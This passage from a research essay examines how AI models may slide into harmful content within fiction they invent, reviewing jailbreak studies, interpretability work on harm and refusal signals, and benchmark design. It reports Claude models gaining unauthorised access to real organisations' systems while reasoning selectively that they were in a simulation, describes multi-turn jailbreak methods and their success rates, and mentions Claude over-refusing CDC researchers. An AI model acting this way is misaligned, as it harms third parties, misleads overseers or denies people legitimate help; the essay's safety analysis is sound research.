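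The two approaches probably differ most in borderline cases such as the heist novel. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a reply contains detailed steps. Good judgment is harder to check, but it can account for things that a rule about steps leaves out, such as whether the speech at the rally is long enough to reuse.

### Real actions in an unreal setting

Rules about text don't settle what a model may do with tools. The 2025 exception for transforming a user's material applies to information, not actions, so a model may translate Odile's letter to the apprentice, but the exception doesn't cover sending it. OpenAI said one reason for the October 2026 update was that its models now take more consequential actions.

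Under a rule in the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task is described as a simulation or looks like one. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects and thinks it should cover all effects. The exception for explicit instructions is also a weak point, because a user could mistakenly or dishonestly tell the model to regard everything as imaginary.

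Some models have already acted on real systems in a setting that testers described as unreal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four such incidents, which occurred in security exercises built by an outside partner. Each of the four Claude models involved received a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to find on it. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

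The first public account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July and covered three of the incidents. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but by September it considered this explanation too generous.

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system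 was real. The long run before each piece of evidence seems to have affected how the model interpreted it. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

The case of an unnamed research model is closer to an honest mistake. After long testing whether the internet it had reached was real, the model concluded that it was in a complete replica. It later recognised its error and stopped at once. In most of Anthropic's reruns, however, the model carried on, which makes the case less reassuring.

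Claude Opus 4.7 was instead mistaken about whether it had permission. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right in this test, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

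Testers, not the models, invented the fictional setting. They told the models that it was a simulation and gave them a task that called for an attack. The models also ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic normally adds before release. The incidents therefore can't show how often a model would start to act on a dark story it had invented itself, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. They show only that treating a setting as unreal can have real effects, and it isn't clear that Mythos 5 believed what it wrote about the simulation.

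## Why refusal training misses the pattern

If a model has learned to decline harmful requests, it ought to stop when its own story starts to produce something dangerous. One argument for why it may not stop goes like this:

1. Refusal training mostly uses single requests whose harmful intent is visible.
2. From these, a model learns to react to apparent intent in the request.
3. In a model-invented scenario, no request shows harmful intent.
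4. The model's own earlier text makes a consistent continuation likely.
5. So nothing triggers a refusal, and the model carries on with the story.

Each premise is at least partly right, but the conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption that the model doesn't react to harm in the reply it is writing. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by measuring models' internal activity. Their experiments used ordinary multi-turn attacks, assigned roles or single prompts, so they provide only indirect evidence about fiction that a model invents.

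### Training on single requests

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set of about 5,000 harmful instructions, on subjects such as illegal activities and hate speech, each paired only with a refusal. Nothing in such a set shows a model what to do when a harmless request leads to a harmful passage.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, explain why this could matter. Common training methods score whole replies to fixed prompts, but in use the model replies to a history that its own earlier replies have shaped. They prove that two models can have exactly the same training loss although one gives an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation and the other never does. Small risks also add up. If a model that has behaved well so far has at least a probability $p$ of failing at each turn, then over $T$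 turns

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe reply}) \ge 1 - (1 - p)^T.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $T = 20$, that is already about 33%.

Refusal training is less limited to single prompts than it used to be, because developers now train on conversations too. Reflection did so for Beam, and *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) presents a set of dialogues with written safety reasoning, meant for training a separate moderator. Under the scoring guide in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, a reply counts as harmless if it corrects dangerous advice from earlier in the dialogue.

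Conversation data may still leave out stories in which the user never asks for anything harmful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's safety test, which has 40 multi-turn conversations for each category of harm, with an average of three turns. Every conversation contains at least one harmful request, so the test doesn't cover such stories. If the training conversations are similar, which the test alone can't establish, the model has had little practice with these stories.

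Single requests may also be enough if training makes better use of them. *TRACE* trained models only on single harmful requests, each with a safe and a rejected reply, but gave different weights to individual words in those replies. Across five models and seven multi-turn attacks, the attacks succeeded 28.98% of the time on average, compared with 52.81% under earlier methods. According to its analysis, what a model learns from a single request can carry over to a long conversation with the same harmful intent. It is hard to say which training request has the same intent as a story about two bakers, so the improvement may not extend to scenarios the model invents.

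### Reacting to apparent intent

If refusal depends on apparent intent, rewording a request should change the outcome even when it asks for the same information. OpenAI showed this by comparing two differently worded requests to o3.

Evidence also suggests that refusal is sometimes determined before the model starts writing. Chat software adds short markers after each user message to show where it ends. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models refused far fewer harmful instructions when those markers were missing. They infer that refusal sometimes takes shape at the markers, after the model has read the request. In a model that works this way, whether it will write the next chapter of a story is largely settled before it begins that chapter.

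But refusing a request is different from judging it harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse requests they internally treat as harmless, and that some jailbreaks make models less likely to refuse without changing their internal judgement of harm. According to the paper's abstract, retraining models to accept harmful instructions also had minimal impact on that judgement. So even if the premise is right about refusals, models may be able to tell more about a text than it implies. The premise also fits newer models less well, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a score for the reply as well as the request.

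### Requests that show no harmful intent

The third premise is true by definition when the model invents the scenario, but it usually isn't in ordinary multi-turn attacks, so evidence from those attacks may not apply here. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) suggests that the later messages in such attacks may be more explicit about their harmful intent. A model might detect those attacks from the messages alone, yet find no sign of harm in them when the user only asks what happens next.

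However, a mild message can look less mild in context, as "what happens next?" does once Odile has swapped the sugar. Husieva and Alvarez found that models' internal signals separated harmful conversations from harmless ones better when the models had the whole conversation than when they had only the latest message. The history therefore contains usable evidence of harm that the latest message lacks. Some of that evidence came from the attacker's earlier messages in their attacks, but in a model-invented scenario it would have to come from the model's replies.

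### How accumulated text changes a model

A language model continues the text it is given, so a story that already has a villain makes more villainous acts likely. Accumulated text can also change how a model answers other questions, even without an attack.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question before and after another task. In one version, two models debated moral dilemmas or whether to answer a query with safety implications. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. In another version, the models read long political texts and nobody tried to persuade them. Grok 4 then changed its position in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. The reading results are better evidence about ordinary use because each side in the debates was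 trying to win, even though the debates weren't attacks.

Behaviour also shifted. In tasks where each action implied a position, GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. In longer persuasion tests, stated positions changed early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

To find out which part of the reading had caused the shift, Geng and colleagues also blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question, but this had no consistent effect. They think the overall framing of a long text matters more than particular facts in it. That would make long stories a concern, but they didn't test creative writing, and a shift in opinion about a ban on single-use plastics is very different from helping someone commit a crime.

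Models can also drift away from their usual character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an earlier study that found significant drift in Llama-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three models moved from their default character, the helpful assistant, in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models moved furthest in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, and stayed close to the assistant in coding and writing conversations. But requests for creative writing in a particular voice were among the messages that caused drift, and the request for Odile's diary page is of that kind.

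In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The model gave harmful answers more often as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the assistant. The researchers assigned these roles, so a villain that a model invents might have a weaker or stronger effect.

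These results show only that history matters, whereas the fourth premise claims that the model's own text causes the effect. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, the content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. They conclude that how assistant-like a reply is depends mostly on the newest message, not on how assistant-like the earlier replies were. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiments with reckless advice, harmful replies in the history had almost no effect until the user asked for more in the same style. But users write their messages in response to the story so far, so the effects of the newest message and the history are hard to separate.

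### Looking for recognition inside a model

Even if all four premises hold, the model might recognise the harm while it writes, in the sense that its internal activity differs between harmful and harmless text. This doesn't require any awareness. Developers need to improve the model's recognition if it fails to recognise the harm, or connect that recognition to refusal if it recognises the harm and continues.

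A model processes text in layers. At every layer it produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, the technical name for a piece of text. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each of them. A representation direction is a direction in this space of numbers along which two kinds of text differ. The usual way to find one is to collect harmful examples $D^+$ and harmless examples $D^-$, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

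$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|} \sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|} \sum_{x \in D^-} h(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for example $x$. Researchers then scale $v$ to length 1 and score any new text by its projection $s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$, which measures how far the text's activations extend along $v$.

Suppose each token had only two numbers, and harmful examples averaged $(5, 2)$ while harmless ones averaged $(1, 2)$. The difference is $(4, 0)$, or $(1, 0)$ after scaling, so the averages differ only in the first number. A new text with activations $(4, 7)$ would score 4, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

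Such a direction could be a by-product of something else, so researchers also change it to test whether it affects the model's behavior. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which deleting one direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Changing activations along a direction while the model runs is called steering. Zhao and colleagues steered along a separate direction for harmfulness, which made models treat harmless instructions as harmful.

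To measure how well a score separates two groups, researchers often report its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big).$$

If three harmful texts score 9, 6 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 1, the harmful text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A useless score would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't determine where to draw the line between harmful and harmless. It also doesn't show that the model uses the difference for anything.

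### Replies that look benign

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, wanted to know why a defence called circuit breakers stops most single-message jailbreaks but not Crescendo, the gradual escalation method. Circuit breakers are a form of training that works on activations instead of the wording of replies. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model and train a second copy so that its activations on harmful examples, $R_{cb}$, point at right angles to the frozen copy's, $R$. The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

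$$\max\big(0, \cos(R, R_{cb})\big).$$

The first term of the circuit-breaker loss reaches zero when the model's activations on harmful examples are at right angles to the original model's. A second term keeps the activations on harmless examples roughly where they were. When a model with circuit breakers starts to produce harmful text, its activations no longer support a sensible continuation, and the output can turn into gibberish.

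In earlier tests of circuit breakers, single-message attacks of kinds not used in the defence's training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten turns on Llama-3-8B. These succeeded 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers and 64.2% of the time against the original.

They then examined five successful conversations they had made by hand. In each, they kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received. Classifiers trained on single-turn examples, and more than 99% accurate on new ones, labelled every token of the final reply. The share of tokens labelled harmful fell as the model received more of the conversation, and the biggest drop usually came with the first added turn. The share rose again when the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt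 request for the same content.

The same reply therefore looked harmful after an explicit request and mostly benign after a mild conversation. This helps explain why circuit breakers failed, because they had learned to disrupt the kind of activations that follow explicit requests. It also supports the premise that models react to apparent intent.

The same experiments give less support to the idea that a model's own text leads it further in the same direction. When Bullwinkel and colleagues presented the whole history as one user message, so that nothing marked the replies as the model's own, the results were nearly identical. Hiding the content of the earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations and changed little in others, where the user's messages probably had more influence.

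This small study covered five conversations, one attack, and one model in two versions. The researchers caution that their classifiers may respond to some other difference between single-turn examples and long conversations rather than to harmfulness. Each conversation began with a forbidden goal, so none was a scenario the model invented.

### Harm that becomes easier to detect

The later study by Husieva and Alvarez seems to contradict this. They ran three attack frameworks, including Crescendo, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and computed harmfulness directions from pairs of harmful and harmless goals matched by topic. The matching makes a direction less likely to capture, say, chemistry instead of harm. They then measured AUROC early, midway and late in the conversations, using goals that they had not used to compute the directions.

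Harmful conversations became easier to separate from harmless ones over successive turns, especially for Crescendo and one of the other frameworks. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model. They also found that the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with refusal-related ones, so a model could detect increasing harm without coming closer to refusing.

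However, "refusal-related" is a loose label. Their refusal direction is the difference between attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed, according to a judge's score for the last reply. An attack can fail without a refusal, for example because the answer was vague. They acknowledge this, and say that their analysis is correlational and doesn't identify what causes an attack to succeed. If later messages in the attacks were more explicit, that could also explain part of the rise in AUROC, and that part would not appear when a user only asks for the next chapter.

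The two studies measured different tokens, so both results may be right. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the tokens of the model's final reply, while Husieva and Alvarez looked at the end of the user's message, before the reply starts. (According to their methods section, Husieva and Alvarez measured harmfulness at the last token of the message, but their abstract places the effect at the marker that follows it.) A model could represent the conversation as harmful when it finishes processing the user's message, and then represent its own reply as harmless while generating it.

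The two studies also used different measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied a boundary their classifiers had learned from single-turn examples, whereas the clearest results in the later study came from directions that Husieva and Alvarez computed from multi-turn conversations. A high AUROC only requires harmful conversations to score above harmless ones, so even the harmful ones could all fall on the benign side of a boundary learned from single requests.

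### What happens to the refusal signal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tested whether conversation history causes compliance or merely accompanies it. They kept the final question the same and changed what came before. Shuffling the earlier scenes, cutting some of them or inserting a refusal all made the model less likely to comply. Removing the history lowered the failure rate by 25.5%, though this doesn't show how much history an attack needs. Because the tests changed the history directly, they are better evidence that context matters than a correlation would be. However, they don't isolate the effect of the model's own replies, and the testers supplied the role that the model played.

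Li and colleagues also measured the refusal signal inside Llama-3-8B. At the last layer, its projection onto the refusal direction was 2.35 for an openly harmful prompt, 0.13 after the first turn of their conversations, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. They describe this as a steady decay, but about 94% of the drop came between the openly harmful prompt and the first turn. They also point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing score low on this direction. A low refusal signal during a story is therefore expected whether or not the story is harmful.

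Fictional framing may by itself weaken a model's refusal signal. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (Peng, Deng et al., July 2026, for a 2027 conference) found that activating a model's internal representation of a scenario weakens this signal, at least when the scenario comes from the prompt. A scenario the model invented earlier in the conversation might have the same effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

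Chua and colleagues measured the same models at both the end of the prompt and the start of the reply, which the two studies of multi-turn harmfulness did not do. They used three kinds of single-message attack. Before the reply began, one had suppressed the signal for harm and another had suppressed the signals for both harm and refusal. The third, which gave the model a persona and so is the closest of the three to fiction, had suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact.

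Once the models were writing, the harm signal returned, strongly for two of the attacks and moderately for the third. The researchers think it was too late by then for the models to change course. When they trained models so that the harm and refusal signals rose together, attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often on average. This drop is roughly what one would expect if the models had been recognising harm without acting on it.

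When answering a single message, a model seems to recognise harmful text as it writes it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found little sign of this in replies at the end of a long conversation. The difference could come from the mild build-up or from their use of a different measure. If the build-up is responsible, a model-invented scenario is probably more like the long conversation than the single message, because it contains no disguised harmful request.

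Another possibility is that the model prepares a refusal but never expresses it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two models towards a compliant persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at the layer where they had added it brought the rate back to 96.8%, and removing it two layers later restored the rate to 85.9%. Removing a random direction had no effect. Because removing the persona direction restored refusal, Zhong and Li argue that the model had computed the refusal all along.

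The evidence is too limited to show that this is why a model writing as Odile doesn't object to her plans. The researchers changed activations directly and used no conversations, and the persona they used was an obliging assistant rather than a villain. Also, 56.2% of the steered replies were incoherent, so most of the lost refusals didn't turn into usable harmful answers.

### An experiment that could decide

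To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need scenarios that models actually invented, including some that end in operational content. They would also need to pair each one with a story that is equally long and dark but contains nothing usable. Without these pairs, they could mistake a low refusal signal or a sinister tone for a finding. In every conversation, they would measure the harm and refusal signals on the same scale, both at the end of the user's message and throughout the reply.

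Then they would intervene at the turn where the harmful passage appears:

| What the model may be doing | Harm signal in the reply | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognising the harm | Low, as in the matching story | Raising the harm signal |
| Recognising it without preparing a refusal | High | Raising the refusal signal; raising the harm signal further should do little |
| Preparing a refusal without expressing it | High, with a refusal signal in earlier layers | Removing the character's direction in later layers |

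The harm signal could be high at the end of the message and low in the reply. That would reconcile the studies by Bullwinkel and Husieva, and would mean that recognition fades when the model starts writing.

Raising the refusal signal makes models refuse harmless requests too, so a refusal alone is little evidence that the model recognises harm. Zhao and colleagues test the model's judgement separately by asking it whether an instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. For a harmless instruction, steering towards harmfulness changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering towards refusal generally leaves it at "No", which shows that the model's judgement hasn't changed. Asking the same question after a chapter of the story would show whether an intervention had changed the model's judgement of the chapter or had only made it refuse.

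The matching stories would also show whether the intervention had made the model more likely to refuse in general. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that raising the harm signal in a small model restored many refusals of harmful requests but also made it refuse many harmless ones. If the matching stories drew refusals as often as the dangerous ones, the results would provide little evidence about recognition.

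A second set of interventions could test how much the model's own earlier replies influence what it writes next. Researchers could replace the activations from those replies with activations from a harmless version of the story, leaving the user's messages alone, and then do the reverse. Husieva and Alvarez recommend this kind of replacement, known as patching, along with steering. If the harmful passage disappeared only when the activations from the replies were replaced, that would directly support the fourth premise.

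Any such experiment would have to include models that reason before they reply. Most internal measurements so far come from small open models that don't. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. The harm might also appear in a model's private reasoning but not in the story, so researchers would have to measure and alter the reasoning too.

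## How the pattern is tested and what a success rate means

Most tests of multi-turn attacks examine only what the model writes, not its internal activity. A tester talks to the model, a judge reads its replies, and the researchers report an attack success rate. This rate is hard to define when the model invents the scenario, because the usual tests start from a harmful goal someone wrote in advance. Even with such a goal, the rate depends heavily on how long the tester may keep trying and on who judges the result.

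### The parts of a test

The goals usually come from a shared list such as HarmBench, so that different researchers test the same requests. The tester may be a person or a second language model. Some automated testers prepare all their messages before the conversation starts, while others write each message after reading the latest reply. A tester with prepared messages can't adjust to the story the model makes up, so its later questions may not fit the plot.

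The query budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts the tester may use. Suppose the goal is Odile's forged note about the fair, and the model declines to write it out in the third turn. The tester can reword the third message and send it again (a retry) or start a new conversation (a restart). Ten messages might be enough for one conversation and a few retries. Fifty allow several different stories, and the goal counts as achieved if any one of them produces the note.

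In many methods, the tester uses the judge's score both to count successes and to decide during the conversation whether to go on, retry or stop. If the judge is lenient, the tester may stop as soon as the model sounds willing, before it has written anything useful.

### Budgets and judges in MT-JailBench

To find out how much these choices matter, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five published attack methods in one framework, MT-JailBench, which they released in May 2026. They ran each method with the settings from its original paper and up to 50 messages per goal. Then they limited each method to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

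They varied the judge as well. Each method came with its own, and the stricter alternative counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two of the three gave a yes or no, and the other scored harmfulness on a five-point scale. On GPT-4o, the success rates in percent were:

| Method | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
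|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |

Crescendo rose from fourth place in the first column to first in the last, while Foot-in-the-Door fell from third to last. ActorBreaker was more sensitive to the budget, losing 34 points when it was reduced. Foot-in-the-Door lost only 7.5 points to the smaller budget but 69.2 to the stricter judging, so most of its apparent success consisted of replies that its own judge accepted and at least one other judge did not.

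On GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell even more, from 81.1% under its original settings to 11.3% with the small budget and three judges. X-Teaming had the highest success rate on that model under the strict conditions, at 25.2%.

The last column isn't the true rate either. Requiring three judges to agree can never raise a result, and it lets the strictest judge overrule the other two even when it is wrong. How much the drops differ is more informative than the final numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe MT-JailBench as a tool for controlled comparison, not an absolute measure of a model's safety.

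Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. If the goals are treated as a random sample of $n$ requests and the measured rate is $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.75$ and the 159 goals in this test, the standard error is about 0.034, which gives a 95% margin of roughly ±7 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain why Crescendo seemed to do better with fewer messages.

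All 159 goals were set before the conversations began, so these figures don't measure scenarios that models invent. They suggest, though, that a success rate for such scenarios would mean little unless it were reported with the budget and the judge.

### Conversations without a target

A standard judge compares the output with a fixed goal $T$, but when the model invents the scenario, nobody knows in advance whether it will involve a forged note, a break-in or nothing harmful.

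The test would be circular if researchers picked the worst thing in a finished conversation and used it as the goal. The conversation would always match that goal, so every conversation with a dark moment would count as a success.

It would be better to give the tester a secret goal and forbid any message that states it. The judge could then score the output against $T$ as usual, with one added condition:

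$$\exists\, t \le N \ \text{ such that } \ J(O_t, T) \ge \tau \ \text{ and } \ T \notin q_1, \dots, q_t.$$

Testing for a preset harmful output needs few changes to existing benchmarks, but it would miss much of what could go wrong. If the tester wants a forged note and the model instead explains how to open a locked flour store, the judge records a failed attempt. The test also leaves out users with no harmful goal, such as someone who only wanted a nice story about bakers.

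Covering those users takes a rubric, a written scoring guide that asks the same questions about every conversation. For this pattern, it would have to score where the malicious element came from, whether later replies built on it, and what operational content is left once the story is gone. A model with tools would need a further score for real actions. Adding these scores into one total would hide what matters, as a few invented cases show:

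| Conversation | Source of the malicious idea | What is left without the story |
|---|---|---|
| Odile spoils the sugar and gloats in her diary | Model | Nothing useful |
| The user asks for a scene with a forged note, and the model prints the note | User | A usable note |
| The user asks how Odile spent the evening, and the model has her forge a note and prints it | Model | A usable note |
| The model invents a poisoner and describes only her loneliness | Model | Nothing |

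Only the conversation about Odile's evening has both a scenario the model invented and content that could do harm outside the fiction. A judge that scored how dark the content was would probably rank the conversation about the poisoner highest, and a judge that checked only for usable text couldn't tell the two forged notes apart.

The source of an idea is probably the easiest part to score automatically, because a second model can check the user's messages for it. Operational content is harder to score, because the story-removal test requires knowledge of the subject and has to cover the whole conversation.

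The rate would also need a new denominator. Without a list of goals, researchers would have to count conversations:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{conversations where a model-invented scenario yields operational content}}{\text{all conversations tested}}.$$

The success rate depends on how the stories begin. A story about two smugglers will produce operational content more often than one about two bakers, so a researcher could raise or lower the rate by choosing different openings. It would help to compare the steered conversations with ordinary ones that have the same openings. If 6 of 200 steered conversations (3%) and 5 of 200 ordinary ones ended in operational content, the steering would have achieved almost nothing, and the 3% would mostly reflect how the model writes crime stories.

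### How stories mislead judges

Fiction can make a reply look more dangerous than it is. A villain may promise to reveal everything and then describe her plan too vaguely for anyone to use. A judge that looks for the model's willingness to comply will count this as a success.

A judge can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take a harmful passage for harmless fiction. This may happen when the useful details are scattered among dialogue, descriptions of weather and expressions of remorse, or when a character condemns a method that the narrator has just described in full.

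Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, published in July, try to deal with both mistakes by removing the wrapping before they judge the reply. Their system, also called JailMeter, uses a language model in several roles. It first cuts a reply into small units of meaning, then selects those that bear on the original harmful question. One checker scores how well the selection answers the question ($s_{rel}$), and another scores how free it is of unnecessary material ($s_{con}$). The system combines them as

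$$Q = s_{rel} - \beta\,(1 - s_{con}),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the leftover padding counts.

Suppose someone asked for a false notice about a village fair and received a whole chapter about Odile. The system first selects the notice and a thunderstorm. This selection scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.4 for conciseness, so with $\beta = 0.5$, $Q$ is 0.6. Dropping the thunderstorm raises both conciseness and $Q$ to 0.8. The system revises the selection until $Q$ stops rising or it reaches a fixed number of rounds, and then judges whether the selection fully answers the question.

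This is close to the story-removal test, except that JailMeter needs a question in order to know what to keep.

To test the system, Huang and colleagues applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions on GPT-4o mini. They discarded replies that contained phrases of refusal and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. A reply counted as a success only if it understood the request and answered it completely. Three people independently labelled 100 of the replies, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.86. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance,

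$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c},$$

where $a$ is how often the labellers really agreed and $c$ is how often they would agree if they gave out the same mix of labels at random. If the 100 replies had the same mix of successes and failures as the full set, a kappa of 0.86 means that two labellers agreed about 95% of the time.

JailMeter matched the human labels on 97.27% of the replies. Other judges did much worse and erred in different directions. In the comparison below, precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that people also called successes, and recall is the share of the human-labelled successes that the judge found. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

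| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of replies it would count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 22% |
| JailMeter | 93.24% | 94.52% | 22% |
| HarmBench (language-model judge) | 52.68% | 80.82% | 34% |
| JailbreakRadar | 23.61% | 98.63% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT | 69.23% | 25.71% | 8% |

On nearly the same replies, the success rate would be 92% under JailbreakRadar and 8% under StrongREJECT, both widely used judges. JailbreakRadar tends to accept any cooperative reply on the right subject, whereas StrongREJECT requires the reply to be specific and convincing.

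Overall accuracy hides such errors because most of the replies were failures. A judging method based on Llama Guard, a safety classifier, found none of the successes and still scored 77.88%. A more capable model doesn't necessarily judge more accurately. StrongREJECT's precision and recall fell to zero when the researchers ran it on GPT-5.1, and JailMeter's accuracy dropped to 91.21% when they switched it from GPT-4o mini to the larger GPT-4o.

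JailMeter leads the other judges partly because Huang and colleagues built it around the same criterion they gave the human labellers, while some of the other judges had to decide whether a reply was harmful or broke a policy. Only one of the 11 jailbreak methods centres on a fictional scene, and in that method the attacker supplies the fiction. The 97.27% is therefore weak evidence of how JailMeter performs on long stories that a model invents.

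JailMeter has two other limitations when used on this pattern. In multi-turn attacks it evaluates only the final reply, so it would miss a recipe spread over several chapters. It also measures whether a reply answers a question, not whether the answer is harmful. When Huang and colleagues gave it 100 harmless instructions with helpful answers, it correctly labelled all of them as successes. If a researcher entered "what happens next?" as the question, any good next chapter would probably count as a success, even if Odile did nothing wrong in it.

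### Human testers in 2024

Before automated multi-turn testing became common, human testers showed how little single-message tests covered. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B, through an ordinary chat window. The goals were 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people tried each goal, each for at most 30 minutes and without knowing about the others' attempts. Human reviewers checked the claimed successes, with GPT-4o as a final filter.

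On three of the defences, the human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined rate of six automated attacks, even though the combined rate counted a goal as a success if any of the six achieved it. For the fourth defence, a closed model called Cygnet, its developers' paper reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, while people succeeded on 70.4% of the goals. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these two figures directly, because they didn't run the automated attacks on Cygnet themselves.

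Automated results didn't predict which defence would hold up best. Cygnet looked stronger than a related open defence in automated tests, but human testers broke it more often.

The study doesn't show that conversation alone explains the difference between the human and automated results. The automated attacks had one turn each, while people had as many as they could fit into half an hour and could also adapt, start again and change how random the model's replies were. More than 91% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but nobody tested whether the same people could have succeeded in one.

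The testers assigned each success to one of seven main tactics, and fictional framing appears only as an example within one of them, alongside urgency and emotional appeals. The study also produced the MHJ collection, but the researchers removed all the model's replies before releasing it to reduce the risk of misuse. As a result, readers can't tell from the public version how often the model was the first to introduce something malicious.

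### Evidence from deployed products

The defences in that study were research models. Products such as ChatGPT have extra safeguards around the model, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, in a statement about users in distress, that these work more reliably in short exchanges. They can weaken in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. OpenAI gave no measured rate, and it was discussing people who talk about their own lives, not fiction.

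In July 2026, Cisco researchers reported that they had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, with success rates of up to 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). This figure isn't comparable with MT-JailBench's because it is a maximum rather than an average and the two tests used different goals. The researchers also steered the conversations towards a subject they had chosen beforehand, so even if some of the conversations contained a story, the test didn't measure harm that a model invents without being asked.

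Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. An attack success rate doesn't measure such over-refusal, so a low rate can mean either that a model is safe or that it refuses people it should help.

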